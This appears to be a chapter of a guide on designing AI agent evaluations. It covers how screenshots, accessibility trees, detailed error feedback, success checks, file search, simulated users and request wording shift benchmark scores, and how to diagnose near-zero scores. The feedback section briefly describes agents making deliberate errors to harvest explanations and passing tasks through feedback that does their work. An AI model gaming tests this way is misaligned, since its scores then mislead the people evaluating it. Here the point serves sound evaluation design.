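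GPT-5.4 did slightly better without the tree, but this depended on how crowded the page was. On uncluttered pages, it scored 86.1% with screenshots only and 81.6% with the tree. On moderately cluttered pages, it scored 72.6% with screenshots only and 82.3% with the tree. A benchmark with uncluttered pages could therefore lead an evaluator to think the tree is useless to this model.

On controls that need a precise value, such as sliders, models averaged 53.8% with the tree and 56.2% without it. Agents usually found the right slider but could not drag it to the right place, and a better description of the screen does not fix that.

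Structured text can also reveal too much. The code behind a web page may contain labels and values that users don't see, including ones that programmers added for testing. Guan and colleagues kept the target values out of everything the agent could read and stripped the testing labels from every page. Otherwise, the tree might have contained the answer.

*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers several operating systems, uses screenshots alone in its main tests because accessibility trees can be incomplete or missing, while screenshots are available everywhere. Results may also depend on whether the agent has to fetch an image or receives it directly. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering software, putting the reference drawing directly in the agent's message turned 15 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures into successes and 5 of its successes into failures.

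When an agent receives both a screenshot and text, the two can disagree, for instance because the page changed after the harness captured its text. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited the text behind real web pages to contradict the screenshot, then asked models what the page displayed. GPT-5.4 answered correctly 93% of the time from the screenshot alone. When it also had the false text, it followed the text in 51% of the cases it had previously read correctly. For the other models, this figure ranged from 30% to 75%. An evaluator who supplies both should check that they match at every step, because otherwise an agent that reads screenshots well may fail by trusting incorrect text from the harness.

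### Explained errors as a substitute for seeing

Feedback can also give the agent information that it would otherwise have to get by looking. Tupini, Liden and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AsgardBench* with 108 household tasks of 12 types, set in simulated kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms. One type is making toast and serving it on a plate. The same instruction can require different steps depending on the scene. For example, the plate may be dirty, and the sink may contain food that the agent has to remove before the tap will run.

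Tupini and colleagues removed most other sources of difficulty. A "find" command puts the agent in front of an object, so it doesn't have to navigate, and the simulator picks a cupboard with enough space. The prompt lists the objects, the actions and the rules, including that the agent must hold a sponge to clean a dish. At each turn, the agent writes a plan for the rest of the task, but the harness carries out only the first step. It then sends the agent one image from before that step and one from after. The agent mainly has to notice what is in the room, keep track of it and change its plan.

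There are three levels of feedback:

- With no feedback, the agent sees a list of the actions it has tried.
- With minimal feedback, which is the standard setting, each action on the list is marked "Success" or "Failure".
- With detailed feedback, each failure comes with a reason, such as "Mug must be in the SinkBasin to clean."

Tupini and colleagues also ran the tasks without images. The agent still had the list of objects, the rules and its own history, but no picture to show which dishes were dirty. The table gives the median percentage success rate in each condition. A dash means they did not run that combination.

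| Model | Images, no feedback | Images, minimal | Images, detailed | No images, no feedback | No images, minimal | No images, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 76.5 | – | – | 36.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 72.5 | – | – | 35.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 71.3 | – | – | 25.0 | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 14.2 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.9 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
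| GLM-4.6V | 23.1 | 30.6 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 23.4 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.2 | 5.8 | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

With minimal feedback, the seven best models all did more than twice as well with images as without. Images made almost no difference to the other two, which rarely succeeded either way.

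Qwen3-VL-235B is the clearest case of feedback replacing sight. It succeeded in 38.3% of tasks with detailed feedback but no images, and in 32.4% with images but minimal feedback. If error messages give the reason for a failure, an agent doesn't need to see whether the potato is in the sink. It can assume that everything is in order, try the tap, and use the error message to correct itself. This is why Tupini and colleagues leave explanations of failures out of the standard setting. *AsgardBench*, Microsoft's summary of the work, warns that detailed failure information raises performance but "can mask the real problem".

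For some models, detailed feedback only partly substitutes for images. Without images, it nearly doubled Kimi-K2.5's success rate to 41.4%, still far below the 68.8% the model achieved with images and minimal feedback. GPT-4o gained 17.8 points from explanations when it had images and only 4.4 when it did not. The explanations seem to have complemented the images, perhaps by correcting GPT-4o's misreadings. They also moved it from fourth to second among the six models that Tupini and colleagues tested in every condition.

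The paper states that detailed feedback improved every model's performance, but with images, Kimi-K2.5 fell from 68.8% to 66.4%. This drop suggests that a model that already sees and plans fairly well may gain little from explanations, though it is small enough that it could be chance. Tupini and colleagues could have tested this idea on the three strongest models, but they did not run them with detailed feedback because of the cost.

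It is also hard to tell what kind of help the explanations gave. "Mug must be in the SinkBasin to clean" repeats a rule from the prompt, so it helps an agent that forgot the rule. Another message in the paper, "Cannot pick up Egg as it is not visible", reports a fact about the scene. Microsoft suggests that varying the feedback can show whether a gain comes from better perception, memory or planning. The three existing feedback levels cannot quite do this, because detailed feedback contains both kinds of message. An evaluator could separate them by adding one condition that explains only which rule the agent broke and another that reports only facts about the scene.

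A benchmark can also withhold too much feedback. Kimi-K2.5 lost 13.6 points without the words "Success" and "Failure". Some appliances in this simulator look almost the same on and off, so an agent may have no way to see whether its action worked. Objects the agent is holding float at the bottom of the picture and can look as if they are on a counter, even to a person, so Tupini and colleagues draw a translucent hand over them. When they removed the hand, GLM-4.6V's success rate fell from 30.6% to 15.7%. In these cases, the extra information makes up for a defect in the simulator, so failing without it does not necessarily show a weakness in the agent.

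### Telling the agent when it has finished

Agents also need to know when a task is done. *Inhabitant* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2026) presents an agent that directs a simulated person around an apartment to do chores, such as putting a cube in a basket and kicking a ball under a table. The agent specifies a few seconds of movement, examines the result, and keeps the movement or tries again. It can always read the positions of the body and the objects as text, so removing feedback does not change what it knows before it acts.

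After each attempt, the agent normally receives images of the movement and a success check, which reports whether the whole task now meets the grader's criteria. The agent can also request measurements, such as the distance between the hand and the cube. The table shows Claude Opus 5.5's success rate on 20 of the tasks when the team removed the measurements, the success check or both.

| Feedback | With success check | Without success check |
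|---|---|---|
| Images and measurements | 95% | 85% |
| Images only | 85% | 70% |

Each task was run once, so five percentage points correspond to one task. Without the check, the agent therefore completed two fewer tasks when it had measurements and three fewer when it didn't. That difference is too small to show that measurements make up for the missing check. The result on the full set of 75 tasks is more reliable. With measurements available, removing the check lowered the success rate from 98.7% to 86.7%, a difference of nine tasks. The agent usually failed by stopping before it had finished.

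The success check helps the agent more than a measurement does. An agent told that the hand stopped four centimetres short of the cube still has to decide how to correct the movement and whether the chore is complete. The check removes the second decision, and the harness ends the run as soon as the agent keeps a movement that passes. A score with the check shows that the agent can reach the goal at some point within its budget. The evaluator has to remove the check to show that the agent also recognises the goal.

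Reporting only the success rate would hide most of the effect that measurements had on the quality of the work. With the check in place, removing measurements reduced the number of successful tasks by only two, but it raised the average number of attempts per task from 14.8 to 22.7 and nearly doubled collisions with furniture and walls.

Feedback on one task may also help little with later tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, studied agents that draw lessons from their failed attempts. Giving the agents the grader's verdicts and other feedback helped them better understand what went wrong, but brought only limited gains on tasks they had not seen. Success with rich feedback is therefore weak evidence that an agent would later succeed without it.

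### When exact state slowed an agent down

More accurate information does not always raise the score. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, had OpenAI's o1 control a robot arm to solve a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent had to work out these dependencies and free a specific part within 20 steps. It received camera images, camera images with depth information, or a text description of every part's exact position.

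The agent solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials in each of the three conditions. It reached eight successes by step 11 with ordinary camera images, but not until step 15 with exact state, even though it misread the results of about 22% of its actions with camera images and about 5% with exact state. The errors with exact state apparently came from hallucinating changes that contradicted the text it was given.

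Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings were helping. They tested this in a simulation that gave GPT-4o the positions as text. With a set probability, the simulator reported the opposite of what the agent's action had done, though the puzzle itself still updated correctly. With accurate reports, GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded about 2.85 times as often, or in roughly 66% of trials. The success rate fell again when more of the reports were false.

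The likely reason is that GPT-4o kept getting stuck in loops, repeating the same sequence of three or more moves. Trying to move a blocked part changes nothing, so the agent sees the same state again and has no new reason to try something else. A false report interrupts the loop. Loops were least common at the 40% level, where success also peaked, and trials with loops tended to fail.

This is a small study of old models. With ten trials per condition and the same number of successes in each, the difference in o1's speed could easily be chance. The simulation is larger, with 30 trials at each noise level, but it used a different model. Zenkri and Brock present it as evidence for a plausible mechanism, not as an explanation of the robot's results. The camera images may also have helped o1 by showing something about how the parts fit together. Zenkri and Brock doubt this, but their experiments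 do not rule it out.

Even so, the study shows why an evaluator should not treat an agent's score with exact state information as the highest it could achieve. An agent with perfect information can still waste steps repeating itself. If it does better with worse information, that isn't evidence of better reasoning. A harness that flags repeated moves would be a more sensible remedy than one that gives the agent false information about the state.

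### What each choice tests

| What the agent receives | What success shows | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | It can read the screen well enough to do the task | With a mouse, misplaced clicks can hide good planning |
| Text taken from the screen, or an accessibility tree | It can plan and act from a readable description | The text may be out of date, incomplete or more revealing than the screen |
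| Exact state | It can plan when it has nothing to interpret | The state may leave out useful details of the picture |
| No feedback except the next observation | It can notice whether an action worked | The environment may not show the result |
| Success or failure of each action | It can work out for itself why an action failed | Unlimited attempts allow it to guess |
| A reason for each failure | It can act on corrections | It may not need to see or diagnose anything |
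| Measurements | It can turn an error into a better attempt | Success rates may miss gains in precision |
| The grader's verdict on the whole task | It can reach the goal eventually | It may not know when to stop |

Evaluators sometimes want to test whether an agent uses its tools well without also testing whether it can interpret images. *ABRA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that assist with radiology, makes this possible by including tools that return simulated findings from image-analysis software. This design is reasonable as long as nobody presents the result as evidence that the agent can read scans.

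### Spotting feedback that does the agent's work

One easy test is to write a short script that uses only the error messages. On the panel, the message "M tripped, because F2 was already on" identifies the switch to turn off. A script could try M, press RST if the message mentions the emergency power-off, turn off any breaker named in the message, and try M again. It would get M to stay on without observing the panel or being given any of its rules. If a script like this can complete most of a task, an agent's success with the same messages is poor evidence that the agent diagnosed the problem.

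The evaluator can also hide the observations and keep the feedback, as Tupini and colleagues did. If a good score barely falls, the feedback is probably supplying information the agent was meant to get from the observations. A low score in both conditions is less informative, since the agent may be failing for some other reason.

The run records may show agents making errors to get information, for example by trying every breaker in turn to collect the explanations. The evaluator can discourage this by making errors count against the score or by limiting how many are allowed. AsgardBench, for example, ends a run after ten impossible actions in a row.

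If the feedback reveals too much, the evaluator can often make it less specific instead of removing it. For example, the message "M did not stay on" tells the agent what happened, so it won't be misled by a blurry screenshot, but the agent still has to find out why.

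## Matching the information available in real work

An employee who has to restart an unfamiliar panel seldom gets an explanation of every fault, but usually has somewhere to look or someone to ask, such as a manual on a shared drive or a manager who knows when the power failed. An evaluator who wants to predict how an agent will perform at work can imitate this by giving the agent little more than the goal and having it find or ask for the rest.

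### Building the condition

1. Choose a job, a workplace and a date. List what a competent newcomer to that job would have on the first day.

2. Put everything else where that person would find it. Some of it belongs in files, among the irrelevant files that a real workplace also has. Some of it only a colleague would know, so a simulated colleague can hold it and answer when asked.

3. Charge for searching and asking, either by using up the agent's time or steps or by lowering a score. If questions are free, the agent can ask about everything and never has to judge what it needs.

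4. Leave out anything that somebody could know only by solving the task. The date helps here, because a record that did not exist when the work began cannot be in the folder.

For the panel, suppose the agent takes the place of a maintenance technician who started this morning.

| Information | Where it is | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The request to restore power, the available actions, and how to open files and call the building manager | The prompt | None |
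| The positions of the switches | The screenshot | None |
| The rules for the emergency power-off, the breakers and the fans | The panel's manual, in a shared folder with 200 other documents | One action per search or document |
| How long the street supply was off | The building manager | Five actions per call |
| That the emergency power-off is engaged, and the right order of switches this morning | Nowhere | The agent has to work it out |

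If the manual gives the battery life as four hours and the manager knows that the supply was off for nine hours, the agent can infer, without being told, that the batteries ran out. A direct restart takes 21 of the 60 actions. The other 39 are more than enough to read the manual and call the manager once or twice, but not to call about each of the 16 switches.

A real building might also have a log of the last outage, so the log belongs in the folder, even if it records a sequence that worked. In that case, the evaluator should make sure that different breakers stayed on this time, or the agent could copy the log.

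### What agents lose when they have to search

In many workplace benchmarks, an expert writes each task and picks the files it needs, so the agent doesn't have to search for them. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured how much picking the files in advance changes the score. Before adding any tasks, they rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from materials that a real company had donated. Each agent occupies a "seat", a job with its own permissions, on a particular date. The seat and date determine which files the agent can open. Every seat has access to hundreds of files, and some have access to 775.

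The eight tasks, such as auditing a change of supplier, come from events in the company's history and have 72 grading criteria in total. Two experts picked the files they thought each task needed, usually about nine. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol then did every task both ways.

| | Everything the employee could see | Files an expert picked |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
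| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed when the agent had read that evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Criteria failed without reaching the evidence | 175 of 864 | 63 of 864 |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |

Agents that found the evidence did about equally well in both conditions, so the hundreds of extra files hurt mainly by making the right ones harder to find. A score with hand-picked files is therefore a reasonable measure of how well an agent analyses documents, but it is too optimistic for an employer who plans to give the agent a login and a shared drive. The size of the 8.7-point difference is uncertain. With eight tasks from one company, its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points.

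Picking the files for the agents also changed how they compared. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points when both had to search and by 7.7 when neither did. Hua and Lian conclude that much of Claude's lead over Grok came from finding evidence. That seems right for Grok, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol trailed Claude. The amount of evidence Sol reached rose more than it did for either of the other two, yet Sol still finished 19 points behind Claude. Its main difficulty was apparently using the documents once it had them.

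### Facts that only a person knows

An agent cannot find a fact by searching if it exists only in someone's head. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* tests whether agents notice such gaps. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases. They removed, contradicted or made ambiguous three to five facts in each task's instructions. For example, one question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

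The agent can fill these gaps by calling a tool named `ask_human`. Without that tool, they would be hidden requirements. A language model compares the agent's question with a list of the gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The team kept a task only if models almost never passed it without asking and at least one model usually passed it with all the answers supplied.

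Agents tend to discover the gaps by working on the task. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases, it asked about only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access.

The charge for asking is a separate score called Ask-F1. It combines precision P, the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, with recall R, the share of the gaps that the agent asks about:

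Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and its Ask-F1 when it had to ask.

| Model | Databases, all facts supplied | Databases, must ask | Ask-F1 | Software, all facts supplied | Software, must ask | Ask-F1 |
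|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 |

These falls are large partly because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, independently. It will ask about all four in only 14% of attempts, and has about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39.3% on the database tasks, even though this hypothetical agent asks about most of the gaps. Recall is therefore a better measure than the pass rate of how often an agent asks about gaps, though the pass rate is closer to what an employer would experience.

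Newer models are much better at this. In the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.33, both about twice Claude Opus 4.6's 38.33. The ranking doesn't specify its measure, and Claude Opus 4.6's score is much higher than the paper's results would suggest, so the ranking's scores are comparable only with one another. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so newer models may have trained on them.

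How often an agent asks also depends on what the evaluator tells it about asking. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial harnesses with different instructions. GPT-5.5 in Codex went from 7% to 53% after they added strongly worded instructions, including a warning that it would fail if it did not ask. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code went only from 3% to 15% with similar changes. It responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code.

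An evaluator can get a very low or a respectable score from the same agent by changing a few sentences in its instructions. To keep the test realistic, those sentences should be ones an employer would plausibly write, such as "Call the manager if you need to know something that isn't in the files". A threat of failure mostly tests whether the agent obeys threats. Anyone who publishes the score should also publish the wording used.

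### Guidance held by a simulated researcher

The colleague in HiL-Bench is unusually helpful, always giving the exact answer to a well-aimed question. Real colleagues may be brief, indirect or long-winded. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts 200 scientific tasks from five existing benchmarks into conversations with a simulated researcher. It runs each task with four different researcher personalities and once with none specified. The agent never sees the personality profile.

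Forty of the tasks come from ASI-Bench. The agent receives only the goal and data, while the researcher has the guidance on method. The agent has to propose an approach and get it approved before starting, then submit its results for review. Because these meetings are compulsory, an evaluator who wants to measure initiative should count only the questions the agent chose to ask.

The rules for dividing up information would also suit other benchmarks. Every task-specific fact the researcher holds must come from an identifiable passage in the original task, and anything the task leaves unspecified stays unknown. The researcher's notes distinguish fixed requirements from optional advice. Only the grader has the reference answers and hidden tests, so the researcher cannot leak them. The agent must be able to discover every requirement within its allotted turns.

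Across 23 models, average scores with the four personalities ranged from 15.6 out of 100 for GPT-5 nano to 50.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. Models that were better at questioning did not always score higher. On a subset of tasks with facts deliberately missing, Gemini 3 Flash recovered 90% of those facts and Gemini 3.7 Flash recovered 75%, yet Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16 points higher overall.

For most models, the personalities changed the average score by only a point or two, but GPT-5 mini did 5.3 points better with them and GPT-5.5 did 5.9 points worse. These differences are hard to interpret because each model played both the agent and the researcher. GPT-5.5 may have coped badly with difficult colleagues, or it may have played them more convincingly than other models. Using a single fixed model as the researcher would have made the agents easier to compare. Since every run included a researcher,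 the results also do not show how much consulting one helps.

### Requests as people write them

Evaluators can check the opening request against real work more easily than the other information an agent gets. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compared the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro with 718 real requests from developers to coding agents. Of the real requests, 88% contained little or nothing beyond a statement of the problem, compared with only 7% of the benchmark descriptions.

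In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang rewrote SWE-bench issues as ordinary user requests. Kim and colleagues point out that this changed several properties of each issue at once, so it could not show which ones mattered. They therefore sorted the sentences of 381 issues by type, so that they could remove one kind of information at a time and change the style separately.

With realistic requests, all seven models they tested solved fewer tasks. The average fall was 6.4 percentage points, and MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. Further tests on four of the models showed how unequal the different kinds of information are:

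| Change to the request | Average effect on tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Bug report in casual style, with the same information | 0.0 points |
| Bug report without steps to reproduce the bug, software versions and miscellaneous details | −1.8 points |
| Bug report without the desired behaviour, after those other removals | −8.0 points |
| Feature request without the reason for wanting the feature | −3.4 points |

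An evaluator who tries to make a request realistic just by shortening it could therefore get almost any result, depending on which sentences they cut. It is safer to match the kinds of information that real users include and omit.

Some of the 8-point fall may come from hidden requirements, because the original tests still grade the solution and the agent cannot ask what the user wanted. The lower score is a fair prediction of how the agent would perform for someone who sends one short message and is then unavailable, but most people would answer a question. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) starts the agent with a short request and gives the full issue to a simulated user, whom the agent can message.

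### Noise from simulated people

A simulated colleague makes the test more realistic but adds another model whose behaviour affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same agent's success rate changed by nearly 9 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the average reward of one GPT-5.5 agent ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the user it was paired with. These differences are as large as many gaps between competing models.

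Careful design can reduce the noise. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about two points between simulators, and a manual review found errors in 4 of 312 replies. HiL-Bench goes further by storing the answers in advance, so the model behind `ask_human` only has to decide whether a question matches. But a sensible question that nobody anticipated gets the reply "irrelevant question".

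Bias is harder to deal with than noise because running more trials does not remove it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and volunteered more information at the start. In a test of whether agents ask for what they need, this gives agents some of the information they should have had to ask for, and the effect may not be visible in the scores. Premature disclosure was the most common fault in *UserProxyBench*, yet the agent's pass rate was only 4 points lower when it occurred.

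Automated checks on the simulator may miss such problems too. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately made a simulated user favour one agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four existing suites for checking simulators detected the bias. Evaluators should use the same simulator for every agent, repeat some runs with a simulator from another developer, and read a sample of conversations to see whether the simulator volunteered facts. Claims about real users also require some runs with real people.

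### Workplaces differ, and so do experts

Because workplaces vary, an evaluator can build more than one version of the test condition. One version might have a tidy folder and a manager who answers the phone, while another might have a manual for the wrong panel. Reporting the scores separately would show a buyer how much the agent depends on good records, whereas an average would not represent either workplace.

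Even for one workplace, experts may disagree about what a task needs. In the pharmaceutical company, the two experts chose different files for five of the eight tasks. One expert left out a document that all 14 criteria of a task depended on, and this was noticed only in a check before the runs. On another task, the share of criteria that agents passed was 13 percentage points lower with the experts' files than with all the company's files, although agents reached the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suspect that both experts left out records that help make sense of that evidence.

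They also report that switching from one expert's files to the other's changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. This figure probably overstates the disagreement, because it averages the sizes of the differences and ignores their direction, so chance alone would push it above zero. For three tasks, the experts had picked identical files. One of these, an assessment of a drug's shelf life, had the largest difference. Judging by the published figures, agents passed 66.7% of criteria with one expert's folder and 80.0% with the other's, though both contained the same seven documents. An evaluator who wants to measure disagreement between experts should first run one expert's version twice to see how much the score varies by chance.

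Using the employee's real permissions avoids much of the problem, because nobody has to guess which files matter. It doesn't avoid all of it, since reviewers found one criterion for which even the whole company lacked enough evidence. Simulating this setup is also expensive, at roughly $18,000 for these eight tasks. A company testing agents for its own use can do it more cheaply by taking a copy of its shared drive from before some past event, giving the agent the permissions of whoever handled that event, and grading the result against what a good employee should have done.

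## Finding the cause of a near-zero score

Even in a realistic test, every run may fail. Suppose an agent is given the technician's job and fails all 20 attempts to restart the panel. The cause could be what the agent knew, saw, clicked, remembered or planned, or the simulator may not have registered clicks on RST. The score would be the same in every case, so the evaluator can't tell from it what to fix or what to conclude about the model.

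### Where a score of 0.48% came from

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten video games from the 1990s, three of them secret. The agent receives the raw screen and a prompt that covers the game's objectives and controls. It gets no map, no text extracted from the screen and no data from the game's memory. Each game has checkpoints taken from a video walkthrough, and the agent's score depends on how far through the walkthrough the last checkpoint it reached comes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for the best average over the ten games, at 0.48%.

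Slow responses were an obvious possible cause, because the games keep running while a model chooses an action, and an enemy may move in that time. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran three of the games in a version that pauses until the model responds, and the best score rose to 1.6%.

The score with pausing is about three times higher because it is averaged over fewer games. In both settings, the leading agents reached only one checkpoint, the first in Kirby's Dream Land, which is worth 4.8% of that game. That averages to 0.48% over the ten games without pausing and 1.6% over the three games with pausing.

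Zhang and colleagues also estimated by hand how far each run got, including runs that reached no checkpoint. Averaging their estimates over the three games that appear in both versions gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Real time | Paused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.03% | 2.15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.02% | 2.07% |
| GPT-4o | 1.22% | 1.99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.07% | 1.07% |

The paper states that every model did considerably better with pauses, but on these figures only GPT-4o did. The other six gained less than a third of a percentage point, and Llama 4 Maverick gained nothing. With one run per game, even GPT-4o's gain could be luck. The small gains don't show that slow responses were harmless, because an agent that can't find the door will stay in the room however long the game waits.

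A zero in the official scores also means different things in different games. An agent earns its first 0.8% of Doom II by finishing one short level. Civilization's only checkpoint is winning the game, so an agent could build a large empire and still score 0%. GPT-4o's official score was 0.09%, about a fifth of the two leaders' scores, but the finer hand estimates for the seven public games put it level with them, at 1.05% against 1.07% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.00% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a floor effect, since the official ranking depended almost entirely on which agents reached one checkpoint in one game. The hand estimates still support the paper's main conclusion, because no agent got far beyond the start of any game.

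Some runs were also very short. GPT-4o's run of Doom II cost 17 cents. To save money, Zhang and colleagues stopped a run if, for example, the agent spent 100 steps on the same screen or used $30 without reaching a new checkpoint.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. Near-zero scores can rise quickly, as they later did on ARC-AGI-3. Newer benchmarks have also changed how they score failure. *GameWorld* (2026), which has 170 tasks in 34 games, reports progress separately from success. It also pauses every game while the model thinks.

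### Checking the interface and reading the runs

A broken interface can keep every model's score at zero. Zhang and colleagues checked their interface by playing the games through it themselves. They saw only the latest frame and had a delay of at least half a second before each action. They still reached the first checkpoints of Kirby's Dream Land and Doom II, so the interface probably doesn't explain failures in those two games.

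The check did not cover every game, and it could not catch errors in the prompts, because a person who knows a game can ignore a wrong description of it. The prompt for the MS-DOS games described a red grid over the screen to help the agent aim the mouse, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no grid. The prompt for Pokémon Crystal described the home town and starting creatures of an earlier Pokémon game. These mistakes probably lowered scores only slightly, since the agents also struggled in games with accurate prompts, but an evaluator should find such errors before blaming the model.

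Another check is to run a scripted player on the same task. If it succeeds with the same observations, actions and budget as the agent, those were enough for the task. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple programs consistently beat language models at search tasks, however many steps were allowed.

Zhang and colleagues also built three practice games to test basic skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked on all ten circles in one game and solved eight of ten mazes in another, but it completed only one of ten exercises that required dragging a marker along a path. In The Incredible Machine, a puzzle game in which players arrange objects with the mouse, an agent that drags this badly might score zero even if it understood the physics well.

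The run records show more causes. In The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening, Llama 4 Maverick noted that the door was to the bottom left but kept pressing "down". In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash fired all its ammunition at an enemy that was already dead. GPT-4o overwrote its notes on where it had been and walked back and forth between the same areas. All of these runs scored zero, and the agents apparently failed at acting, seeing and remembering, respectively.

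Missing rules are a weaker explanation for a near-zero score, at least for Doom II. Besides the objectives and controls, its prompt describes what doors look like, how to aim and how many key presses turn the player by 90 degrees.

Extra help can still make a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not even obtain its first Pokémon in Pokémon Crystal, yet it finished the similar Pokémon Blue on a public stream called Gemini Plays Pokémon. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the stream's harness, which had special tools for finding paths and managing memory. The person running the stream also revised the prompts and sometimes gave the agent direct instructions. The model could therefore finish such a game with enough help, but too much changed at once to tell which help mattered.

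### How much a run of failures rules out

Before looking for a cause, an evaluator should check how low the success rate really is. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and its runs are independent, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest value of *p* that leaves a 5% chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

An agent that fails all 20 runs could still have a true success rate of nearly 14%, at 95% confidence. With more runs, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. The evaluator would need 299 straight failures to bring it below 1%. Even then, the limit would apply only to this panel, and the agent might do well on another.

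In *CivBench* (2026), agents play the strategy game Civilization VI. GPT-5.4 lost all eight of its games, while Claude Opus 4.6 won two of eight. Eight losses are compatible with a true win rate of up to 31%, above Claude's observed 25%. If the two agents were equally good and won two of the 16 games between them, the same agent would get both wins about 47% of the time. *CivBench* presents its results as descriptive because it has too few games to compare models.

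Zhang and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on Doom II five times. It scored zero each time, and they concluded that more runs would have changed little. But five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. Better evidence for their conclusion is their estimate, made by hand, that the model got only about a fifth of the way to the first checkpoint. Measuring how close an agent came can be more informative than counting further failures.

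### Why fixing one problem may barely help

Suppose an agent needs four things to restart the panel: the rules, a correct reading of the screen, accurate clicks and a memory of what it has tried. Without help, it has each of these in 30% of runs, independently of the others. Its success rate is then 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

| Needs the evaluator supplies | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| One | 2.7% |
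| Two | 9% |
| Three | 30% |
| All four | 100% |

An evaluator who suspects that the agent lacks the rules might add the manual and test again. The manual raises the success rate from 0.8% to 2.7%, but with 20 runs of each version, there is a 49% chance that both will score zero. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take roughly 750 runs of each version. The evaluator could easily decide that the manual makes no difference, then make the same mistake about the other three needs.

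The manual's effect is much easier to detect if the experiment starts with everything supplied. The agent then succeeds every time, and removing the manual cuts its success rate to 30%, a drop that 20 runs would show clearly. The manual multiplies the success rate by the same factor in both experiments, but only this one produces enough successes to reveal it.

An agent's needs are seldom independent, so adding one thing at a time can mislead. In the Minecraft experiment, for example, text observations and named actions helped Claude Opus 5.5 only in combination. Removing one thing at a time can also mislead, because the agent may have a substitute for what the evaluator removed, such as detailed error messages in place of a picture. It therefore helps to test both by adding things and by removing them.

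### An oracle test on SWE-bench

*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared very sparse information with full information on 56 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the sparse version, the agent received a one-paragraph summary of the issue and could question a simulated user who knew the rest. In the oracle condition, it had the complete specification from the start. The table shows what the paper calls productivity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

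| Model | Summary, with a user to ask | Full specification |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.135 | 0.387 |
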